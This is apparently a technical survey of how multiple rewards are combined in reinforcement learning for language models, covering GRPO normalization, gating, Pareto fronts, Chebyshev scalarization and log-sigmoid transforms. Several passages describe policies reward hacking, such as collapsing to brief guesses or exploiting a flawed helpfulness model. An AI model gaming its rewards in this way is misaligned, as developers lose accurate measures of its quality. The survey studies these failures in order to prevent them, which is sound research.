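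In the negative setting, the pattern held for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters stayed close to that of correctness-only training for most of the run, then collapsed to 4.4%. Results varied more in the brief setting. Some Llama policies kept accuracies of 55% to 62% by reasoning within a 128-token limit. The 30-billion-parameter model alternated between guessing and reasoning and ended at 57.9%, compared with 70.8% when trained for correctness alone.

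### Summing without group normalization

Dr.GRPO's failures show that the easier reward can take over even without division by the standard deviation. Theorem 1 also applies to Dr.GRPO and to exact policy gradient, which uses no groups, because the shortcut earns more under the equal sum however the policy is optimized. Summing the rewards also causes the bias toward high-variance rewards, while the division causes only the cancelling of weights. Li's team applied Dr.GRPO only to the equal sum, so their experiments do not show whether a small secondary weight would have worked without the division. By their calculation, that weight would have to be below the success rate, a demanding condition on hard problems.

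The division can still make a takeover much worse. Yuan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same three mathematics rewards with different algorithms. Before this training, the model's accuracy was 55.9%.

| Weights | GRPO | GDPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and fixed | 37.5 | 52.5 | 54.3 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 57.2 | 57.8 |

PPO and GDPO avoided most of the decline in performance seen with GRPO under the same fixed weights. Neither improved on the untrained model, which suggests that the equally weighted sum of rewards cancelled any benefit of training. PPO and GRPO also differ in more than normalization, and these results too come from single runs.

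Dropping the division can also hurt training. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, GRPO without it produced no correctly formatted responses in any of five runs, while 76.3% of responses from ordinary GRPO were correctly formatted. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness dominated the sum. The division probably helped because it magnified the format reward in groups where every response had the same correctness reward. The same effect that cancels a developer's small weight can therefore also strengthen a useful reward with a small scale. *CONCUR* (2026) reports that removing the division lowered mathematics scores by more than six points relative to its reference run.

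Per-reward normalization did not stop the easier reward from taking over in Li's experiments, although it worked well for translation. MO-GRPO corrects for differences in scale, but a guess can still earn the brevity reward more reliably than a genuine attempt earns the correctness reward. In the theoretical model, MO-GRPO can preserve genuine attempts if they often earn both rewards. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, η has to exceed 0.18, and the policy must not start with too many shortcuts. At η = 0.2, genuine attempts won when the policy started with 45% genuine attempts and 5% shortcuts, but lost when it started with 50% and 20%.

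### Gating the secondary reward

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating, credits the secondary reward only when the response has earned the primary one. With a gate weight g, the reward is

r_primary × (1 + g r_secondary) / (1 + g).

With g = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. The conditioned length reward in *GDPO* uses the same idea. A wrong answer always has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive. By Theorem 2, training in the two-reward model then converges to genuine attempts from any starting point and for any positive g, as long as ρ is above zero and η is below one.

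The method also chooses which reward to treat as primary. It trains a policy on each reward alone for 300 steps and picks the reward that causes the smallest KL divergence per token from the starting policy, on the reasoning that shortcuts are responses the starting policy would almost never give. The method picked correctness every time, and the other rewards moved the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far. The team acknowledges that a small divergence does not guarantee that a reward reflects what the developer wants.

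The gate reduced performance more on some tasks than on others. In the brief setting, it shortened responses by 33% and 44% compared with correctness-only training, and the share of problems solved in four attempts fell by 2.8 and 5.3 percentage points. The larger model's single-attempt score fell by 6.5 points. The Llama models' scores fell further, from 76.6% to 65.7% and 62.7%. Performance barely fell in the negative setting and in programming, and programs trained with the 60-millisecond reward ran about 11% to 14% faster.

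Normalization may explain part of this drawback. When every response in a group is correct, only brevity varies, so g cancels as w did in the group with no correct answers. If three of eight correct answers are short, each of those three again has an advantage of 1.29. Training therefore favors brevity at full strength on easy problems, and the policy may also shorten its responses to problems that need longer reasoning. *CONCUR* makes a related observation about gated rewards under GDPO, where the secondary reward is still the only one that ranks the responses in such a group, even with a smaller weight.

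### Whether this is Goodhart's law

Both teams emphasize that the failure can occur even when both rewards are accurate. A nine-token guess is brief, so the brevity reward still measures brevity when the policy collapses. The correctness reward is also accurate, and it falls, so neither component is overoptimized.

However, the sum does fit Goodhart's law if it is a proxy for something else the developer values. Suppose the developer's true goal is also a weighted sum of the two rewards. In Li's model, the shortcut is worse by that standard only if the true ratio of secondary to primary weight is below ρ. A developer who values brevity as much as correctness gets the best available policy. For everyone else, equal weights misstate the relative value of the two rewards, and optimization exposes the mistake. The rewards for negative answers and for readable Japanese differ in that the measures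 themselves are flawed, and the policies exploited those flaws in the ordinary way.

The right remedy depends on whether the easier reward has taken over or the policy is exploiting a flawed reward model. Averaging five accurate measures of brevity would not fix a takeover, because a short guess would still get the same score. Rewarding correctness more strongly is the right response to a takeover, but it would make things worse if the policy were already exploiting a flawed correctness model. A developer can usually tell the two problems apart by recording each component separately. Overoptimization of a component does not show up in that component's own score, but the takeover in Yuan's run did show up in the accuracy reward, which lost almost two thirds of its value in five steps.

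## Trade-offs that no choice of weights can reach

When one reward dominates the others, a developer may try different weights. This works only if some set of weights makes the desired behaviour optimal, and for some trade-offs no such weights exist.

### Points that a straight line can touch

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no attainable outcome is better on one objective and at least as good on all the others. The Pareto front is the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes.

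Each outcome can be plotted as a point, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and brevity on the vertical. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a line with slope −w_1/w_2. A higher sum moves the line outward without tilting it, so the best outcome is the last attainable point that the line touches. If both weights are positive, that point is Pareto-optimal, because any outcome better on one objective and no worse on the other would have a higher sum.

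Where the Pareto front curves inward, some points on it do not maximize any weighted sum. Let p be a point on the front, and suppose that a and b are attainable and that some point q = ta + (1 − t)b on the segment between them is better than p on both objectives. The weighted sum at q is an average of the sums at a and b, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The sum at p is lower than the sum at q, so a or b has a higher sum than p whatever the weights. *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (Tran, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) credits this limit to Das and Dennis (1997).

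Suppose a chatbot can give three responses to a question. A thorough answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for brevity, a one-line reply scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for brevity, and a short paragraph scores 0.4 on both. All three are Pareto-optimal. With weights of w and 1 − w, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so no weights select the short paragraph, which would need to score 0.5 on both even to tie.

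In their lecture notes *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, Emmerich and Deutz (2025) describe a problem in which weighted sums miss almost every Pareto-optimal solution. A designer wants a rectangular plot with a large area and a short fence. Every square is Pareto-optimal, because a square encloses the most area for a given length of fence. For a square with side x, the weighted sum is w_1x² − 4w_2x, which falls at first and then rises without limit. Maximizing it therefore selects either no plot or the largest one allowed. With equal weights, the slope is zero at a side of 2, where the sum is at its minimum.

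Weighted sums reach the whole front if the attainable region is convex, meaning that it contains the entire segment between any two of its points. (The region here includes everything worse than an attainable point.) To prove this, let p be Pareto-optimal. The points better than p on both objectives form a quadrant that does not overlap the region. Since both sets are convex, a straight line separates them, and it must pass through p. The line cannot slope upward, because the quadrant extends without limit upward and to the right. All points on the line therefore have the same weighted sum for some choice of weights, none of them negative, and no attainable point has a higher sum. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) states the same result for engineering design, along with the rule that positive weights always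 give a Pareto-optimal outcome.

### Policies that choose at random

The region of attainable average rewards is convex because a policy is a probability distribution over responses, so any two policies can be mixed. If a third policy follows π_a with probability t and π_b otherwise, its average on each reward is t times π_a's average plus (1 − t) times π_b's. Every point on the line segment between two attainable points is therefore attainable.

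A KL budget preserves this property. Each response contributes π(y) log(π(y)/π_0(y)) to the divergence. This is a convex function of π(y), because its second derivative, 1/π(y), is positive. Adding up the responses gives

KL(tπ_a + (1 − t)π_b ‖ π_0) ≤ t KL(π_a ‖ π_0) + (1 − t) KL(π_b ‖ π_0).

If both policies are within the budget, so is the mixture. Every Pareto-optimal combination of averages therefore maximizes some weighted sum.

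In the example, a policy that chooses at random between the thorough answer and the one-line reply averages 0.5 on each reward, while a policy that always gives the short paragraph averages only 0.4. The short paragraph is therefore no longer on the front, which is the only reason the weights can now reach all of it.

The same holds for tasks with many steps, though this is less obvious because each action affects which situations come next. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved that when policies can randomize, the set of attainable averages is a convex polytope (a shape with flat faces and corners), and that positive weights find exactly the Pareto-optimal policies. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this set is convex for policies that depend only on the current state. They write that researchers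 had believed for more than a decade that it was irregular. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can represent any Pareto-optimal policy for K objectives.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that if policies can randomize, a developer needs only the deterministic policies that are optimal for some choice of weights, and mixtures of them. This is true even if the developer judges the average rewards by a nonlinear rule, as long as the rule never penalizes improvement.

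Finding the right weights can still be hard. In the example without a KL penalty, equal weights give every mixture of the two extreme responses the same sum, and any other weights select one of the extremes. Qiu and colleagues point out that a developer therefore cannot choose among the mixtures by adjusting the weights. Lu, Herman and Yu found that almost all weights lead to a corner of the polytope, where the policy is deterministic. They fixed this by adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the reward, so that the front curves smoothly.

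In RLHF, the KL penalty has the same effect. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show that when each objective is a reward minus this penalty, each set of weights has exactly one optimal policy, and every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some set of weights. But evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced outcomes. If the starting policy gives the three responses equal probability and λ is 0.1, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 raises average helpfulness from 0.48 to 0.83, while raising it from 0.6 to 1 adds only 0.17. The method in *SURF* estimates how far the outcome moves along the front as the weight changes, then chooses weights that divide this distance equally. In the paper's experiments, including some on language-model alignment, this covered the front more evenly than the alternatives.

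### Averages and individual responses

Convexity guarantees the right average rewards, but not that any single response balances them well. The table compares three policies from the example by the equally weighted sum and by two scores based on the minimum.

| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average brevity | Weighted sum | Minimum of the two averages | Average of each response's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
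| Always the thorough answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thorough or one-line, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always the short paragraph | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A developer who averages each reward across responses and then takes the minimum will choose the random mixture, while one who takes the minimum for each response and then averages will choose the short paragraph. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) uses the term "expected scalarized return" for scoring each outcome before averaging. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A weighted sum therefore gives the same score to a policy whose responses are all balanced and to one that alternates between extremes with the same averages.

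Whether to average before scoring or score before averaging depends on who bears the consequences. A company pays for the total number of tokens its chatbot writes, so average length is the right measure of cost. A user who receives a useless one-line reply gains nothing from a thorough answer given to someone else. For helpfulness and safety, scoring each response before averaging is usually closer to what a developer wants.

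*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem by comparing whole distributions of returns instead of averages. By such a standard, the random mixture does not necessarily beat the short paragraph, because anyone who cares about the lower of the two scores would prefer the paragraph.

Stronger optimization gradually removes balanced responses from the policy. With weights of 0.5 each and equal starting probabilities, the exponential formula gives the short paragraph a probability of

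1 / (1 + 2 exp(0.1/λ)).

This probability is 0.31 at λ = 1, 0.16 at λ = 0.1, and about 1 in 44,000 at λ = 0.01. The average of each reward rises from 0.47 to 0.48 and then to 0.50. A developer who monitors only these averages will see both qualities improve and miss that the balanced response has almost disappeared. This is the concentration at small λ that Gans described.

The starting policy can delay the loss of the short paragraph. If it gives that paragraph 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, the short paragraph's probability is still 77% at λ = 0.1, but it falls to 6% at λ = 0.02.

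Best-of-n has the same effect. With equal weights and equal starting probabilities, it returns the short paragraph only if all n samples are short paragraphs, which has probability 1/81 for n = 4.

### Chebyshev scalarization

The standard way to reach the inward-curving parts of a front is weighted Chebyshev scalarization. It sets an ideal value z_i for each reward, at least as high as the best attainable score, and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

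max over i of w_i(z_i − r_i).

In the example, with ideal values of 1 and both weights at 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for each extreme response and 0.3 for the short paragraph. The short paragraph wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625.

Minimizing the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal can reach any Pareto-optimal point p, given the right weights. If p falls short of the ideal on every reward, the developer can set each weight to 1/(z_i − p_i), the reciprocal of p's shortfall on that reward, so that every weighted shortfall at p equals 1. A point with a smaller maximum would be better than p on every reward, which is impossible because p is Pareto-optimal. Qiu and colleagues place the ideal slightly above the best attainable scores, so that no shortfall is zero.

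The method can also return a point that ties for the smallest worst shortfall but is needlessly bad on another reward. Emmerich and Deutz recommend adding a very small multiple of the ordinary sum to break ties. Developers also seldom know the ideal values in advance, so *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for allocating resources, updates an estimate of them during training. On the benchmark's most strongly nonconvex fronts, a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule was the most robust of the methods tested.

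A guarantee about optimal solutions does not ensure that a learning algorithm finds them. In an experiment from *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), agents trained with 11 weightings found more of a nonconvex front under the Chebyshev rule than under weighted sums, but still missed part of it. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of non-dominated options instead of a single score, found most of the front. It also settled after 60,000 steps, while the other two methods took 150,000.

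The Chebyshev rule recovers balanced responses only if the developer applies it to each response. If the developer applies it to a policy's averages, it selects the random mixture, whose averages fall short by 0.5, over the balanced response, which falls short by 0.6. A constraint on averages has the same problem. If a developer maximizes average helpfulness and requires brevity to average at least 0.3, the best policy gives the thorough answer 70% of the time and the one-line reply 30% of the time.

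Other nonlinear rules can also be applied either to individual responses or to the policy's averages. *Projection Optimization* (2025) describes both a p-norm (a kind of generalized average) of each response's scores and a target region for the policy's average rewards.

### Nonconvex fronts of averages

The convexity proof assumes that a policy can randomize freely, that the model can represent any mixture, and that training finds the optimum. If any of these fails, the set of averages a developer can reach may not be convex.

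Randomization is not always available. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that scalarization has fundamental limitations, and they introduced three test problems with known fronts. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* credits them with showing that weighted sums cannot find deterministic policies whose average returns lie in an inward-curving region of the front. The same limit applies when a system picks one response from a fixed list of candidates. *DARC* (2026) applies the supporting-line argument to such a list, but the argument covers only the candidates that a line can touch.

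A ban on randomness matters less for chatbots, because their rewards are averaged over many prompts. A deterministic policy can be thorough on half of its prompts and terse on the other half, which also averages 0.5 on both rewards. Since scores differ between prompts, gradually changing the weights switches the preferred response on a few prompts at a time. With many prompts, the reachable averages nearly fill in the front.

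A limited model can have a nonconvex front even if it randomizes. Suppose a response has two paragraphs, and a simple model makes each one detailed with probability p, independently. Helpfulness is 1 if both paragraphs are detailed, and brevity is 1 if both are terse. The averages are p² and (1 − p)², or 0.25 each when p = 0.5. Any weighted sum of these is a convex function of p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. A model that could give both paragraphs the same style could average 0.5 on both rewards.

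Language models condition each token on the earlier ones, so they can coordinate paragraphs. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) proved that weighted sums and the Chebyshev rule both recover the whole front if the model can represent every distribution over responses and training reaches the optimum for every set of weights. They consider these assumptions easy to satisfy. The second is doubtful, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that standard algorithms fell far short of the optimum.

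Lu and colleagues, who proposed the dynamic weights described earlier, argue that fixed weights are inadequate because the mapping from a language model's parameters to its objectives is highly nonconvex. That alone does not make the front nonconvex, because the front depends on which average rewards the model can reach, not on how its parameters produce them. Jiang and colleagues, for example, describe problems that are nonconvex in the policy but convex in how often it visits each state and takes each action.

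Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, have a similar dispute. Mahapatra and Rajan (2021), in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, object to the common practice of minimizing a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. They give an example with two nonconvex loss functions, where weighted sums miss the middle of the front. Their algorithm looks for a Pareto-optimal network whose losses have a chosen ratio, and sometimes lets one loss rise during the search. It outperformed other multi-objective methods on standard benchmarks, but this does not show that the fronts on those benchmarks curve inward.

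The case for weighted sums is stronger when the network is flexible. Common losses such as squared error are convex in the network's predictions, so averaging the predictions of two networks gives each task a loss no higher than the average of their losses. If a single network can reproduce the averaged predictions, the front does not curve inward. Whether weighted sums miss some trade-offs then depends on the network's capacity and how well it is trained.

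Training that stops at a local optimum can also produce an irregular front. De Weer and colleagues computed trade-offs between properties such as the weight and stiffness of mechanical structures. Each family of locally optimal designs had its own front, and the overall front consisted of segments from several of them, with inward curves and gaps. The policy in the Lagrangian runs of Li and colleagues may also have been stuck at a local optimum, since it did not recover even after training went back to rewarding correctness alone. A different scalarization would not necessarily help, because training could still stop at a local optimum.

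A developer can fill in a nonconvex front of average rewards without retraining by sending each prompt at random to one of two trained policies. Changing the probabilities gives any average between those of the two policies, but it does not create balanced responses that neither policy gives.

### Measured fronts for language models

Published measurements from language models show little evidence of trade-offs that weights cannot reach. Meta trained three chatbots with different weights on Love reactions. At the middle weight, helpfulness fell by about 4%, whereas randomly mixing the other two policies to get the same Love rate would have lowered it by about 5.5%. This result is consistent with a convex front, but three points are too few to determine the shape of the whole front.

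Zhong and colleagues also report convex fronts. They trained one model that takes the weights as an input, on problems with up to ten objectives.

The trade-off almost disappears in other experiments. Lu and colleagues also compared several fixed weightings of accuracy, conciseness and clarity in their mathematics experiments. The table compares weights of 0.5 and 0.25 on accuracy, with the remaining weight split equally between the other two rewards. Each value is an average over the Pareto-optimal checkpoints from training. REINFORCE and RLOO are two other reinforcement learning algorithms.

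| Algorithm | Accuracy, weight 0.5 | Tokens, weight 0.5 | Accuracy, weight 0.25 | Tokens, weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.2% | 701 | 83.7% | 650 |
| REINFORCE | 78.9% | 837 | 77.8% | 676 |
| RLOO | 82.7% | 677 | 83.0% | 565 |

Halving the weight on accuracy shortened the responses with all three algorithms and slightly improved clarity. It lowered accuracy only with REINFORCE, by about a percentage point. With GRPO and RLOO, the policy trained with more weight on accuracy was worse on all three objectives, which could not happen if both policies were optimal for their weights. These differences therefore come from imperfect training or noise, and they obscure the shape of the true front.

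The same uncertainty affects the claim that dynamic weights reach regions that fixed weights cannot. In one GRPO comparison, the version that rewards new combinations of validation scores raised accuracy from the fixed-weight run's 83.2% to 85.0% and cut average length from 701 to 619 tokens. But more efficient training would produce the same pattern on a convex front.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better harnesses, the software that gives an AI agent its instructions and tools. On SecRepoBench, one of its benchmarks, the front contained only two harnesses in the early rounds, and by the last round one harness was best on both objectives. The search still used the Chebyshev rule because that rule rejects a new harness that improves one objective by sacrificing the other.

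### Fronts in proxy rewards and in true quality

All these fronts depend on the scores used to draw them. If imperfect reward models produce the scores, a response that looks like a poor compromise may be the best one available.

In the joint normal model, the responses with the highest equally weighted sums tend to score well on both rewards, because the cloud of responses is an ellipse, which has no inward curves. In the three-response example, the responses with the highest sums are instead extreme on one reward, and such responses may lie outside the reward model's training data.

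Suppose that, for both helpfulness and brevity, a response with a proxy score of s has a true quality of s(1.4 − s), which peaks at s = 0.7. The thorough answer's true helpfulness is then 0.4 instead of 1, and the one-line reply's true brevity is also 0.4. The short paragraph's true score is 0.4 on both qualities, the same as its proxy scores. It now matches each extreme on one quality and beats it on the other, yet no weights on the proxy rewards select it. The random mixture averages 0.5 on both proxies but only 0.2 on both true qualities.

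Monitoring average scores would not reveal the problem, because both proxy averages are below the peak of 0.7 even though every response in the mixture has one score well past it. Caps on average scores, such as those of Moskovitz and colleagues, would fail for the same reason.

None of the experiments described so far tests whether this happens with learned rewards. To test it directly, researchers could train a policy on a sum of learned rewards, group its responses by how unequal their component scores are, and compare each group's proxy scores with separate gold scores.

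A proxy front can mislead even without extreme compromises. The table covers two uncorrelated rewards with equal variance, again assuming that each gold reward depends only on the rise in its own proxy score. It uses the best-of-n law with the earlier made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25. Each proxy gain is given as the distance needed to reach it by optimizing that reward alone, and each pair lists helpfulness first, then safety.

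| Reward optimized | Proxy gains at d = 4 | True gains at d = 2 | True gains at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 4, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Equally weighted sum | 2.83, 2.83 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| Safety alone | 0, 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

At d = 4, all three policies are on the proxy front for that KL budget. The policy trained on the sum has higher true quality than the other two on both objectives, but lower true quality on both than the policy trained on the same sum and stopped at d = 2. The developer would have to change the amount of optimization, not just the weights, to reach the better outcome.

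*Learning Where to Steer* (2026) argues that when a method optimizes several objectives from stored data, the front it recovers is related to the true front only through the proxy's error, and that no method can reduce this error to zero without new measurements of the true objectives. A chatbot developer should therefore compare weights by gold scores or human ratings of the trained policies, at several KL divergences.

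## Combining rewards with diminishing returns or a minimum

A developer who wants each response to do reasonably well on every quality can change the rule that combines the scores. Under a weighted sum, a point of helpfulness always makes up for the same loss of safety. If the developer transforms each reward to have diminishing returns, a point gained when helpfulness is already high makes up for a smaller loss of safety, and training puts more pressure on whichever quality lags behind. In the extreme case, the combined reward is the minimum of the scores.

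### Multiplying the chances of a good response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived such a transformation from the way developers train reward models. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is

sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

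Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response with score r_ref. The probability that a response is good is then p = sigmoid(r − r_ref). Their goal is a policy that writes what the starting policy would write if someone kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, such a policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by p and rescales. The exponential formula multiplies it by exp(u/λ), where u is the reward used in training. With λ = 1, the two match if

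u = log p = log sigmoid(r − r_ref).

Other values of λ raise p to the power 1/λ, which makes the preference for good responses stronger or weaker.

With several qualities, the goal is a response that is good in every respect. If judgements of the different qualities are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the reward becomes

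u = Σ log sigmoid(r_i − r_i,ref).

The independence assumption applies to judgements of a single response, so helpfulness and safety can still conflict across responses. The assumption fails when one quality depends on another. Suppose a medical answer has a 50% chance of naming the right illness, and its treatment advice is right exactly when the diagnosis is. The chance that both are right is 50%, but multiplying their separate probabilities gives 25%. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) deals with such dependencies in rubrics, which are checklists that an AI judge scores item by item. It builds a graph of how the criteria depend on one another and adjusts their scores before adding them.

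The slope of log sigmoid(z) is 1 − sigmoid(z), the probability that the response is not good. A reward one point below its reference has a slope of 0.73, and a reward four points above has a slope of 0.018, so a small increase in the first reward adds about 40 times as much to the total as the same increase in the second.

Wang and colleagues give an example with two responses scored on two qualities. The first response beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, while the second beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum. After the transformation, training with λ = 1 multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 1.8.

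### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiments

The researchers tested this on models that are small by current standards. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters, on half of Anthropic's datasets of 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons. The policy was a small version of PaLM 2, which they trained with PPO for 20,000 steps at several KL coefficients. They also tried best-of-n with up to 191 samples.

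A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both qualities. The transformed sum had a higher success rate than a weighted sum of raw scores at the best of nine weightings from 0.1 to 0.9. This held at every level of KL divergence and in best-of-n. The paper shows the rates only in graphs.

The best-of-n result isolates the effect of combining the rewards differently, because best-of-n on a single reward depends only on how that reward ranks the responses. Under PPO, the gap widened at high divergence, where the policy trained on raw scores declined. In runs with one reward, the transformation also reduced two exploits, which were turning answers into lists and telling users to consult a professional.

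An appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper contains some of the most direct evidence on whether summing rewards hastens overoptimization. The policy trained on the raw weighted sum reached very high harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. They report that at a divergence of about 14 nats, this policy also exploited the helpfulness model more severely than a policy trained on helpfulness alone did at about 18 nats. They argue that the policy had to exploit the helpfulness model to keep its helpfulness score up while becoming more harmless. This result contradicts the simple model in which adding a reward only delays a component's peak, and it fits the concern about conflicting rewards. However, it covers only one pair of rewards and does not locate either peak, and the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies.

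Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the score first did worse than using the raw reward. Without that subtraction, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores determines where the curve flattens.

### Rewards bounded on both sides

The log-sigmoid has a maximum of zero but no minimum. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommend a reward that has both, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses sigmoid(r − r_ref) without the logarithm, averaged over several reference responses. They compared it with other transformations of a single reward by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the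 starting policy's, adjusted for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 |

Clipping probably failed because the running mean rises as the policy finds higher scores, so the cap rises too. The log-sigmoid prevented a collapse but left the policy slightly worse than it started. Above the reference, the sigmoid and log-sigmoid flatten at almost the same rate, so that rate does not explain their different results. The log-sigmoid stays steep for poor responses, and Fu and colleagues also centred it higher, at the 85th percentile of the reference scores, which delays the flattening. They did not test these two explanations separately.

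The sigmoid barely improved the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so a developer did not have to stop training at exactly the right time. The benefit was smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that bounded rewards help mainly by stabilizing PPO's value model, which GRPO does not have.

These experiments used one reward at a time. If a developer adds sigmoids for several qualities, the total is the expected number of qualities on which the response is good. A response that is certainly helpful and certainly unsafe scores 1, the same as one with a 50% chance of being helpful and a 50% chance of being safe. Unlike adding their logarithms, adding sigmoids therefore does not require a response to be good in every respect.

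### From the sum to the minimum

A single formula covers the range between a weighted sum and the minimum. For positive scores and weights that add up to one, the weighted p-norm is

R = (Σ w_i r_i^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

The slope of R with respect to r_i is w_i (R/r_i)^(1−p), so a lower p creates more pressure to raise low scores. The table shows the effect for two equally weighted rewards with scores of 4 and 1.

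| p | Combined score | Slope for the lower score, relative to the higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| approaching 0 (geometric mean) | 2 | 4 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 1.6 | 16 |
| approaching −∞ (minimum) | 1 | unlimited |

At the minimum the weights no longer have any effect. Scores that can be negative need a different formula, such as the soft minimum

−(1/k) log Σ exp(−k r_i),

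which approaches the ordinary minimum as k grows. *C-MORAL* (2026), on designing molecules with language models, compares it with the geometric mean. With k = 1, the score of 1 in the example receives 95% of the pressure. The formula that Hahami and colleagues derived for ensembles has nearly the same form.

*Projection Optimization* applies the p-norm to a policy's average rewards, after subtracting the KL penalty from each. It sets a target region of acceptable averages and repeatedly trains on weighted sums, each time choosing weights that point from the current averages towards the region. In a test with harmlessness and helpfulness, p = 0.5 and equal weights, the final policy was 0.015 from the target. Two methods that used a fixed weighted sum ended 0.078 and 0.103 away, and training directly on a nonlinear combination of the scores ended 1.314 away. The direct method had to replace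 negative scores with zero, which may have left the policy with no signal to improve them. The distances are calculated from the reward models' scores, so they do not measure whether true quality improved.

### What a single reward can express

*Projection Optimization* needs a sequence of weighted sums because no single fixed reward can represent a minimum or p-norm of averages. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied rules that rank policies by their average returns on several rewards. They proved that if any single reward ranks all policies in the same order as such a rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Therefore, no single reward can express an aim that is not equivalent to a weighted sum. The result is a counterpart of John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on combining several people's preferences.

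The chatbot that gives either thorough answers or one-line replies shows why. If we rank policies by the lower of their two average rewards, choosing between the two styles at random ranks above always using either one. But under any single reward, the random policy's average lies between those of the other two policies, so it cannot beat both.

The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- The reward must rank every pair of policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. If only the best policy had to match, a suitable reward would exist for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.
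- The aim depends only on each reward's average return.
- The reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action.

A second theorem appears to rule out diminishing returns as well. When future rewards keep at least half their value at each step, no Markovian reward can make the total return a curved function of the original return for every possible sequence of states and actions. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, such as a chatbot writing one response, where each partial text can arise in only one way. A developer can therefore apply a log-sigmoid or a minimum to the scores of each complete response and train on the result as usual. If an agent can reach the same situation by different routes, the state would also have to record the rewards so far.

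### Four responses under three rules

The table compares the rules on individual responses. Scores are relative to a reference response, so a response that scores zero is as good as the reference. The third response deserves a high safety score, but the safety model underrates it. The fourth exploits a flaw in the helpfulness model.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Log-sigmoid sum | Minimum |
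|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on both | 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.25 | 2 |
| Passable on both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Excellent, safety underrated | 4 | −1 | 3 | −1.33 | −1 |
| Exploit | 20 | −2 | 18 | −2.13 | −2 |

The sum ranks the exploit first, and training with λ = 1 would multiply the exploit's probability relative to the good response by about 1.2 million. The other rules rank the exploit last. Training on the log-sigmoid sum multiplies the good response's probability relative to the exploit by 6.5. This sum can never exceed zero, so a heavy-tailed error above the reference can no longer dominate it.

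The exploit ranks last only because its safety score is low. If it also scored 2 for safety, it would tie with the good response under the minimum and narrowly beat it under the log-sigmoid sum. Diminishing returns remove most of the benefit of exploiting a reward further, but they can't be used to detect the exploit.

### When every criterion must hold

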